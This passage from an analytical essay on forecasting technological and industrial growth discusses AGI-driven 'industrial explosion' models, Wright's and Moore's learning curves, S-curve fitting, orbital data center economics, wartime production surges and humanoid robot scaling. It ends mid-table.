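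The physicist Richard Jones had taken a middle position years earlier in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, but wrote that many components were still "black boxes" and that nobody knew how to get from existing technology to the factories. He was answering advocates who thought a working fabricator was plausible within a decade. Drexler's physics has held up much better than that timeline. Some 20 years after Jones's post, the X made by Cowie and colleagues contained 18 carbon atoms.

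### An economy that builds its own workers

Other researchers have applied the method to the whole economy. They suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, exists and can also control robots. Factories could then build the robots that work in them, and production could grow much faster than the human population. Advocates call this an industrial explosion.

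In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. Output would double because workers become more productive, triple because firms are better run, and double again because office workers move into manual jobs.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Each year, US manufacturers produce value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests that a fully automated sector could double in two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to about a year, although elsewhere in the same note they say "a few years".

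The third stage is nanotechnology. They base their guess at how fast it could grow on animals rather than bacteria, which double within hours but may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they take a doubling time of days or weeks as the limit.

### Binder's input-output model

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses more detailed data in his four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. US input-output tables record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment each industry holds. He uses these tables to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce its own capital.

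The idea is easiest to see in an economy that makes only machines. Suppose that producing 100 tons of machines a year takes 100 tons of existing machines, uses up 25 tons as inputs and wears out another 15. The remaining 60 tons can become new capacity:

growth rate = (100 − 25 − 15) ÷ 100 = 60% a year

With continuous reinvestment, this economy doubles in about 14 months. Binder does the same calculation for all the industries together to find the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which they can all grow if they reinvest everything.

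He assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017, except that computers and $30,000 robots replace the workers. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

| | Doubling time with plants at today's hours (years) | Doubling time with plants running around the clock (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
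| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Consumption makes the biggest difference. Binder's headline figure of about one year therefore requires owners to reinvest nearly everything. How much they would reinvest depends on politics and preferences, and cannot be calculated from the tables.

Today's economy could not grow this fast at first, because it makes too few capital goods, the goods used to produce other goods. Machinery is about 1% of US output but would be 17% of the fastest-growing economy, and the share of basic metals would rise from 0.6% to almost 7%. Money alone cannot close this gap quickly, since a new machinery factory needs machinery too. Capital goods are therefore the bottleneck under the minimum rule. In Binder's model of the transition, investing more than about 70%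 of output brings no extra growth, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) models this shift with 71 broader industries. In the main version, which keeps consumption at its present level, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Its growth is slow because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. The four-year estimate doesn't depend on a single assumption. At today's operating hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even if construction is instant. Running plants around the clock cuts this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays bring it back to about four.

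The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that production methods stay fixed. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets factories drop their offices, use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that needed more workers and fewer machines. His central estimate for the doubling time then falls to between four and eight months, before allowing for consumption. He expects smaller gains from better management than Davidson and Hadshar do. Plants near the top of their industry produce about 50% more than average from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between the best and worst plants.

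### A power system designed to reproduce

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast energy production could grow with better technology. A power system's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by its energy payback time, the time it takes to generate the energy used to build it. Today's solar panels have a payback time of about a year, largely because they contain enough material to survive 25 years outdoors. In a fast-growing economy, a panel could wear out much sooner and still generate many times the energy used to build it, so Binder designs one to last one year.

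His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter. Workers or robots would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. Two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, generate the power. Batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into metal, and release it by letting the metal rust, cover the nights. With 1,000 km of transmission lines, building the system takes about 900,000 joules for each watt of average output:

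900,000 joules ÷ 1 joule per second = 900,000 seconds ≈ 10 days

After adding the energy and time needed to build the factories, Binder finds a minimum doubling time of 16 days. Slow transport between factories could extend this to about a month.

Parts of the design are untested. A catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. Binder also assumes that within 38 days the delivery fleet would handle as much energy as went into building it, compared with 732 days for today's trucking industry. The result is only an upper limit on growth. He thinks robots and computer chips could hold the economy back more than energy, since their supply chains are longer and harder to analyze from basic physics.

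### Objections from both directions

Epoch AI considers fruit flies weak evidence about factories. The flies prove that physical things can double in days, but a critic can always pick an animal that breeds more slowly, and neither comparison shows what machines can do. Davidson and Hadshar have a partial defense, because they use animals only to estimate the eventual speed limit and rely on economic data for the starting speed. Binder's solar design is better support for doubling within weeks, because he calculates the time by adding up materials and energy, but it covers only one industry.

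Others object that superintelligent AI might find designs no human would think of, so calculations based on present designs are a poor guide to what it could do. Epoch AI replies that researchers can start with a more modest assumption, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. A negative result is weaker evidence, because smarter AIs might still succeed where these would fail.

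Physics limits even a superintelligent designer. Binder calculates that if making every material in his solar power system took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, the payback time would fall from about ten days to three. A different design could do better, and he cannot rule out doubling times of several days for tiny machines that use power where they generate it, avoiding transmission.

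*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues on economic grounds that explosive growth requires output to rise at least in proportion to capital, and that growth eventually slows if returns diminish even slightly. Binder answers that returns to capital diminish mainly because the workforce is fixed, and that robots would remove that limit. Natural resources would still be a limit. By his own figures, if mines and wells needed 20 times as much equipment, the doubling time with plants running around the clock would rise from 0.9 years to more than four. But several fast doublings could still happen before diminishing returns of this kind slowed growth.

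Binder also argues that if automation left people one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short, because everyone could move to that task. That estimate is too optimistic if the task takes years to learn.

### Why a possible path has no date

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with Drexler that physics allows advanced nanotechnology. But in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that this is little help in predicting how soon anyone will build it. Drexler's conclusions would be just as true if technology kept advancing at its present pace and took a few more centuries to produce it.

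Binder's results look more like a timetable, but it starts only when AI and robots can do all the work of production, and he writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also argues that no ban would last, because some country would always want the profits. That may be right, but it is a political judgment without support from his production data. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) similarly criticized Binder for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but saying very little about how likely it is.

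A sound design is therefore evidence that an expansion is feasible, and a model with realistic construction times can help estimate how long it would take once it began. In Binder's model, if full automation had arrived in August 2026, when he published his summary, US electricity generation would first double in about 2030. His argument matters mainly for forecasts about the 2030s and later.

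## Learning curves and growth trends, tested on past data

A forecaster can extend the trend in cost or output for technologies that have a sales history, such as memory chips, ordinary solar panels and rockets. Drexler's assemblers and Binder's plastic solar panels have none. Such forecasts are unusually easy to test, because anyone can make one from the earlier data alone and measure its error against the later data.

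### Two laws of falling cost

In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an airplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law has this form:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of output multiplies cost by 2^(−b), a fall of 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts cost by 20%, and ten doublings bring a $100 product down to about $11.

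Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction about the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters now use the name for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year, however much anyone produces:

cost = c × e^(−mt)

Here c is the starting cost, t is the number of years and m is the rate of decline.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated b for 51 products and technologies. The table shows five of these estimates, converted into percentages.

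| | b | Fall in cost per doubling | Fall in cost per year | Yearly growth of cumulative output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 0.07 | 5% | 4% | 43% |
| Primary aluminum | 0.21 | 13% | 2% | 10% |
| Solar modules | 0.38 | 23% | 11% | 37% |
| DRAM | 0.68 | 38% | 36% | 89% |
| Transistors | 0.85 | 44% | 39% | 79% |

Early studies often found a fall of about 20% per doubling, and people still use that figure as a default. The table shows how far off it can be for a particular technology.

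If cumulative output grows by a steady percentage each year, the two laws give the same forecast. The exponent b then equals the yearly decline in log cost divided by the yearly growth in log output. For solar modules this is 0.121 ÷ 0.318, or 0.38, which matches the table.

The laws give different forecasts when someone deliberately changes how fast production grows. If a government pays manufacturers to triple production, Wright's law implies that costs will fall faster, while Moore's law implies that they will keep falling at the same rate. Past data seldom show which law is right, because output has usually grown smoothly. Lower costs can also increase production, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues left this effect out of their model and stressed that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost.

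### What the hindcasts found

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that used only annual output, to capture economies of scale, did worse over short periods. Another formula, which combined Wright's and Moore's laws, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

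Using prices up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five. These margins are typical errors, so many outcomes should fall outside them.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shocks. Their formula for the error is:

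mean squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (T + T²/m)

T is the number of years ahead, m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and K is the typical size of a shock. The T in the last bracket comes from future shocks adding up. The T²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with each year ahead but shrinks with more past data.

For solar modules K is 0.15, so the price typically strays about 15% from its trend in a year. A ten-year forecast based on six years of prices would typically miss by a factor of about three, and one based on 34 years by a factor of less than two.

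Farmer and Lafond then made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. The mean squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. With a correction for these runs, the formula matched the errors at nearly every horizon, though they had chosen the size of the correction to fit those same errors. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. The corrected formula gave a median forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42 and a 5% chance of a price higher than in 2013.

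Their sample probably makes the method look better than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Dropping them is reasonable for studying how progress continues, but someone forecasting a new technology can't know whether it belongs with the 53 or the 13. The original 66 were already a selected group, because much of the data came from published studies of learning curves, and researchers seldom publish a curve for a product that failed early.

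Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise for Wright's law and gave it a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew how much of each product the world would make. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, and their errors were usually similar in size and direction. Information about production therefore adds little to a forecast that assumes business as usual.

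Studies differ on which way forecasts tend to err. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, forecasts more than about 11 years ahead slightly overestimated progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which costs fell faster than every method predicted. That is a small sample, and energy researchers tend to study technologies that are doing well, so the result is a weak reason to make every forecast more optimistic.

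### Why S-curves are hard to fit early

No technology grows exponentially forever, so many forecasters fit an S-curve, which rises faster and faster, reaches a turning point and levels off. In the most common version, the logistic curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been used up:

growth rate = k × (1 − size ÷ ceiling)

Suppose an industry has reached a size of 10 and k is 40% a year. It grows by 39.6% a year if its ceiling is 1,000 and by 39.96% if its ceiling is 10,000. No real dataset is accurate enough to show that difference, so early data reveal k but almost nothing about the ceiling.

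Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, showed that the problem can be worse, because growth in some S-curves doesn't slow at all until the halfway point. Even perfect data from before then would fit any higher ceiling equally well. They also found that fitted curves tend to place the turning point close to the date of the forecast. One study from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect 14 million people in total. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

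Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes (2017), in *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector*, fitted logistic curves to the world's solar and wind capacity up to 2015. They found that solar had passed its turning point in 2013 or 2014 and would level off at 314 to 397 GW. Their most optimistic scenario had wind and solar together reaching 1,800 GW around 2030. By the end of 2025 the world had about 2,400 GW of solar and 1,290 GW of wind, according to IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026). In 2025 alone the world added over 500 GW of solar, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, which is more than the total at which Hansen and colleagues expected solar to level off.

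They had checked their method by fitting curves to data on hydropower and nuclear power up to 1985, and the predicted ceilings were within 20% of the actual values. But by their own estimates, European hydropower had passed its turning point in the 1960s and nuclear power in 1982 or 1983. The check showed that S-curves work once growth has slowed, when a forecast is much less useful. Rypdal (2017), in *Can Limits to Growth in the Renewable Energy Sector be Inferred*, replied that the data could not distinguish logistic from exponential growth.

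The exponential forecast was also wrong, but too high. Hansen and colleagues fitted a constant growth rate of about 35% to 42% a year, which would have taken solar capacity from 229 GW in 2015 to between 4,600 and 7,600 GW by 2025, two to three times the actual figure. The S-curve was too low by a factor of six to eight. Official and industry outlooks also underestimated growth, though by less than the S-curve did. Lafond and colleagues noted that the International Energy Agency, among others, generally expected deployment to slow because of problems such as storage. Growth did slow, to about 26% a year over the decade, but solar capacity still grew tenfold.

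The same dispute has arisen over AI. The research group METR measures software tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to METR's results in February 2026. It placed one turning point in September 2024 and another in the near future, followed by a plateau. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR's chart still showed exponential growth when METR stopped updating it that May. Three more months is too short a time to rule out a plateau, but the work of Sandberg and colleagues suggests that a premature fit would place turning points just before and just after the date of the study, as this one did.

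### Solar and nuclear power

Solar cells and commercial nuclear plants both appeared in the 1950s, but their costs moved in opposite directions. Farmer and Lafond put the price of solar modules at about $1,910 per watt in 1956, in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it had fallen by a factor of more than 2,300. Over roughly the same period, the cost of electricity from new US nuclear plants rose two- to threefold. For several decades, expert forecasts of this cost were about three times too low.

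A forecaster who extended past price trends would have noticed fairly soon that nuclear costs were rising and solar costs were falling. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of nuclear costs rose by an average of 0.13 a year, with typical shocks of 0.22. If those averages had held from the start, about eight years of prices would usually have shown that the rise was more than noise. For solar, about six years would have shown the fall. But those prices come from plants that had already opened, so a utility that ordered reactors in the meantime would have had to rely on a forecast based on little data.

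To do better, a forecaster has to look at the technology itself. Factories make millions of nearly identical solar modules, while a nuclear reactor is a large project that builders adapt to its site and local rules. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* argues that small, modular technologies can spread faster because each purchase is cheaper and less risky, but that their early growth is particularly hard to project.

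Sievert and colleagues turned this idea into a method in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation must be customized, then used past data to convert the ratings into learning rates. Experts are better at giving these ratings than at forecasting costs directly, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. The projected cost ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat).

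This suggests that someone could have guessed in 1960 that solar modules had more room to get cheaper than reactors. It doesn't show that the method would have worked, because the experts already knew the histories of the technologies they rated, and all three had become cheaper. A harder test would include technologies that got more expensive and use raters who didn't know the outcome.

### Launch prices and orbital data centers

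Some companies hope to avoid the shortage of power on Earth by putting AI chips on solar-powered satellites. In the right orbit, a panel is in almost constant sunlight and collects up to eight times as much energy a year as it would on the ground. Whether this is worth paying for depends heavily on launch prices, which have their own learning curve.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan behind Google's Project Suncatcher, with a target launch price of $200 per kilogram. A recent Starlink satellite weighs 575 kg, generates about 28 kilowatts and lasts five years, so launching it at that price would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year. US data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite.

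They estimated that SpaceX's prices had fallen by about 20% for each doubling of the total mass launched. They started from the company's Falcon Heavy rocket, at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched:

doublings = ln(200 ÷ 1,800) ÷ ln(0.80) ≈ 9.85

400 tonnes × 2^9.85 ≈ 370,000 tonnes

That is about 180 launches a year for ten years, if SpaceX's new Starship rocket carries 200 tonnes each time. Different ways of measuring past prices gave learning rates between 18% and 24%, and this small difference has a large effect.

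| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Total mass (tonnes) | Starship launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 11.1 | 860,000 | 430 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 370,000 | 180 |
| 24% | 8.0 | 100,000 | 50 |

The starting point matters even more. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* puts today's price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. If SpaceX had launched, say, 4,000 tonnes when the price reached that level, it would need to launch about 2 million tonnes to reach $200 at a 20% learning rate.

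The calculation also assumes that Starship continues the curve of the smaller Falcon rockets. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of machines that make hydrogen, found that the same learning rate can produce very different forecasts depending on whether experience with one version of a technology also lowers the cost of others. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from Starship's planned design. A launch would cost SpaceX about $460 per kilogram if it used each part once, $60 if it used each part ten times and $15 if 100 times. This estimate is more useful because observers will be able to see whether SpaceX reuses the rockets. Forethought likewise concludes that the case depends almost entirely on reuse. It estimates that orbital solar power would cost the same as off-grid power on Earth if launches cost about $250 per kilogram, and would be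 cheaper than every source on Earth at about $50.

Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that chips won't be deployed in space this decade. He expects launches to become cheap enough eventually, but he has three other objections.

The first is that chips break. Dylan Patel said in a February interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026), that customers send back 10–15% of Nvidia's Hopper chips within two weeks of installing them, and a larger share of the newer Blackwell chips. Operators can't send a technician to replace chips that fail in orbit. Google's engineers found that their chips could survive far more radiation than they would receive in five years, but that test doesn't cover ordinary breakdowns. Their simplest solution to those is to launch spares. An operator could also run the chips on the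 ground for a few weeks and launch only those that still work.

That would add to Patel's second concern, delay. A chip earns nothing while it waits for a rocket. By his figures for the H100, free electricity would save only about 7% of the hourly running cost, less than the loss from a tenth of the chips failing early.

His third objection is that orbital data centers need the same chips as any others. Under the minimum rule, more power doesn't help while chips are the bottleneck. Elon Musk predicted in February 2026 that within five years companies would launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI a year, but Patel's ceiling for world AI chip production in 2030 is 200 GW a year. The rockets would be just as hard to supply. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) uses Musk's figure of 10,000 tonnes of satellites per gigawatt, so 200 GW would take 10,000 Starship launches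 a year.

Patel's firm has since published a more favorable analysis that is still consistent with his view. Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, expect data centers in space to cost the same as those on Earth in the late 2030s, and think they could become viable sooner.

A learning curve gives the mass that SpaceX would have to launch before the price reached $200, here 370,000 tonnes, but not the date. The mid-2030s date comes from assuming 180 launches a year, and someone would have to pay higher prices for the early ones. At 10,000 tonnes per gigawatt, that mass is equivalent to 37 GW of orbital data centers, so the industry that needs cheap launches might have to buy many expensive ones first. Rapidly falling costs also don't guarantee enough supply. Among the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied, only hard disks and transistors fell in cost faster per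 year than DRAM, yet AI companies still face a shortage of memory.

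## How fast production grew in past emergencies and booms

Learning curves and growth trends describe industries in ordinary times, but wars and sudden booms have pushed production far above trend. These episodes suggest how quickly factories can respond when buyers will pay almost anything. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) used them to forecast how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They then made a second forecast from factory construction times and the supply of parts.

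The study is about robots rather than AI chips, but it is useful here because it applies both an outside view and an inside view to the same question. It assumes people would run the expansion without help from superintelligent AI or robots that build other robots.

### Six demand shocks

Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after each shock. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year afterward, an acceleration of 2.24 (2.8 divided by 1.25). The table lists the acceleration for all six cases.

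| | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration | Humanoids made a year by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.24 | 36 million |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.74 | 17 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.45 | 10 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.65 | 320 million |
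| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.19 | 5 million |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.70 | 16 million |

The last column applies each acceleration to humanoid robots, supposing that the shock comes at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then, with output doubling every nine months. Three years contain four such doublings, so output would reach 3.2 million a year even without a shock. The shock multiplies the growth of each of the three years:

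humanoids a year = 3.2 million × acceleration³

Denain and Rivière put the acceleration at 1.4–2.2 "in the most comparable cases", and so forecast roughly 10–30 million humanoids a year. That range fits the four cases other than rubber and drones. Including those two would widen the acceleration range to 1.2–4.7 and the forecast to 5–320 million.

Leaving rubber out is reasonable because the industry started from almost nothing. The case for leaving out drones is weaker. Denain and Rivière mention drones as an example when they introduce the range, although the drones' acceleration of 1.19 is below it. The drone figure is also hard to interpret. An industry that grows 1.32-fold a year takes two and a half years to double, yet Ukrainian drone makers went from small workshops to over 2 million drones a year during the war. The figure may include many drones made elsewhere, in which case it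 understates how fast Ukraine expanded.

The same method works for quadrupeds, four-legged robots that companies already use for inspection and security. Their production doubles every 10 months:

2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3x a year

2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2x a year, or a doubling every 7 months

2.3 × 2.2 ≈ 5.1x a year, or a doubling every 5 months

Denain and Rivière give a slightly wider range, 5 to 8 months. At the fast end, quadruped production would grow faster than any of the six industries did, including rubber, because the method assumes that a shock multiplies an industry's existing growth. If robot production instead grew at the same yearly rates as the six industries did after their shocks, humanoid output would reach between 0.5 million and 20 million a year by the end of 2030.

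Six cases are too few to show which assumption is better. US tanks are the closest match in existing growth rate, since their production was already growing 2.57-fold a year, about as fast as humanoid production in the scenario. The tank case gives similar estimates under the two assumptions, 17 or 18 million humanoids a year.

### What the average rates hide

Production can grow unevenly during a surge, as it did for synthetic rubber. After Japan captured the Asian plantations that supplied most of its rubber, the United States built a synthetic industry at government expense. Factories made 3,721 tons of the main type in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945, according to PSLC, a teaching site about polymers. Output grew 49-fold in 1943, 3.7-fold in 1944 and only 13% in 1945. Average growth through 1945 was therefore 5.9-fold a year when measured from 1942, but 2.0-fold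 when measured from 1943.

Growth in US aircraft production slowed similarly, from about 80% in 1943 to 12% in 1944. This may have been because the armed forces had enough planes, not because the factories had reached a limit. Either way, the humanoid scenario assumes a steady growth rate for three years, which neither industry achieved.

The rubber program also had its own bottleneck in butadiene, a gas that factories could make from petroleum or alcohol. The big oil companies favored petroleum. The economic historian Alexander Field, quoted in Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026), writes that the first butadiene plant was not ready until April 1943. The three big alcohol plants all opened that year and produced far more than their rated capacity, while the three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944 and ran below theirs. Field doubts that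 the D-Day landings could have happened in June 1944 without the butadiene from alcohol. If the government had relied only on petroleum, the same money and urgency would have produced much less rubber in time.

Nearly 7,000 men worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week, to build a rubber complex at Institute, West Virginia. Its three rubber units were running seven months after construction began, and its styrene units after nine months, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

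### Factories and parts for ten million robots

Those times are close to the fastest that Denain and Rivière found for factories today. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China would take six to nine months with unlimited money, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though companies could convert a car factory in six to ten months.

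Denain and Rivière estimated how much factory space robots need using RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the US firm Agility plans to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They counted 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for car factories. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000. All of this looks achievable, but RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on output per square foot rising at least twelvefold.

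For parts, Denain and Rivière applied the minimum rule to the world's yearly production of each one. The tightest are reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that turn fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six:

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

| Part | Humanoids a year that present supply would allow |
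|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position) | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are so plentiful that they hardly limit robot production. The figures in the table assume that robot makers could buy the world's entire supply of each part, so the real ceilings are lower. The figures also assume simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most companies copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

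The limit of 500,000 humanoids is about 30 times the 16,000 that companies made in 2025, and suppliers can raise it. Reducers need precision to within micrometers, while chips need precision to within nanometers, and reducer makers do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think existing expansion plans would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. They find it plausible that reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

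This estimate is less independent of the historical cases than it looks. Growing 10- to 30-fold in three years means growing 2.2- to 3.1-fold each year, about as fast as US fighter production grew in the war. Denain and Rivière support the estimate by pointing to aggressive Chinese suppliers, not by calculating how fast anyone could build reducer plants. Production of other parts would also have to grow. Even with unlimited reducers, present supplies of torque sensors and encoders would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year, so 10 million would take eight times as many of each. Denain and Rivière say their figures for these parts are probably too low, because public data are scarce.

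### Why the two forecasts differ

Denain and Rivière conclude from their analysis of factories and parts that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Producing more than 15 million would need unusual luck. The earlier estimate, based on historical cases, was 10 to 30 million.

Most of the gap comes from the time it takes to build factories. If the shock comes at the end of 2027, companies will spend much of 2028 on construction. Suppose output stays on its old trend that year and accelerates only in 2029 and 2030. The acceleration then applies twice instead of three times:

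3.2 million × 1.4² ≈ 6 million

3.2 million × 2.2² ≈ 15 million

This is almost the same as the 5 to 15 million that an expanded supply of reducers would allow. The forecasts for drones support the explanation, because drone makers can expand without special factories. The historical cases suggest production of 150 to 600 million drones a year. According to the analysis of parts and factories, 100 to 200 million is achievable, and 300 to 500 million is ambitious but possible.

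Subtracting a year may count the same delay twice, though, because the wartime industries also had to build factories. If the historical averages include those slow months, the correction is too large. The lower forecast is still the better one for humanoids, since it is based on a part known to be scarce. But the difference between the two forecasts is small compared with the effect of adding rubber to the comparable cases.

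### Growth rates from the right stage

Energy researchers have used past growth more formally, because many climate plans assume that new technologies will expand very quickly. Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) studied electrolyzers, which use electricity to split water and make hydrogen, in *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*. The European Union wanted about 100 GW of electrolyzers by 2030. The researchers modeled growth as a logistic curve with a ceiling that rises over time. To avoid guessing the ceiling from early data, they set it from policy targets of 100 GW in 2030 and 500 GW in 2050, and they assumed that investors anticipate it by five years.

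The model's 10,000 runs used different growth rates and starting capacities. The starting capacity for 2023 averaged 0.92 GW, a cautious figure because most announced projects did not yet have committed funding. Reaching the target of 100 GW seven years later would require growth of about 95% a year. Wind and solar power in the EU grew by an average of about 50% a year during their fastest period, between 1995 and 2010. With growth rates like those, the chance of reaching the target was 0.2%.

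For an emergency scenario, Odenweller and colleagues used 11 cases of unusually fast growth, including US aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones. Growth in these cases averaged 126% a year, and the chance of reaching the target rose to 49%. The choice of reference class changed the probability by a factor of almost 250. They did not estimate how likely governments were to treat hydrogen as an emergency, so neither probability is a forecast by itself. Apart from COVID-19 vaccinations, which they excluded as an outlier, only US wartime production had grown by more than 100% a year. They noted in Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C?* that no energy technology had ever grown that fast.

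To compare ships with smartphones, Odenweller and colleagues divided each technology's yearly level by its peak and took the growth rate from the early part of the curve. This removes the units and roughly matches the stage of growth. It does not account for the technology's size relative to the surrounding economy, which matters because small industries can grow by high percentages more easily.

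Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, dealt with that problem. Carbon capture plants trap carbon dioxide from power stations and factories so that companies can store it underground. In 2022 working plants could capture 0.04 billion tonnes a year, and companies planned to add about 0.3 billion by 2030. Kazlou and colleagues reduced the plans by a failure rate:

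capacity in 2030 = 0.04 + planned additions × (1 − failure rate)

Between 1972 and 2018, 88% of planned carbon capture capacity failed to appear. At that rate, capacity in 2030 would be about 0.07 billion tonnes. It would be 0.37 billion tonnes in the most optimistic case, in which companies double their plans and only 45% of the planned capacity fails, as with early US nuclear power.

The comparison for the 2030s uses the growth of wind, nuclear and solar power, starting when each technology had the same market share as carbon capture would have in 2030. A carbon capture capacity of 0.07 billion tonnes in 2030 would be about 0.3% of the potential market, and 0.37 billion tonnes would be 1.8%. The table gives each technology's average yearly growth over the ten years after it reached the matching share.

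| Carbon capture in 2030 (billion tonnes a year) | Wind | Nuclear | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
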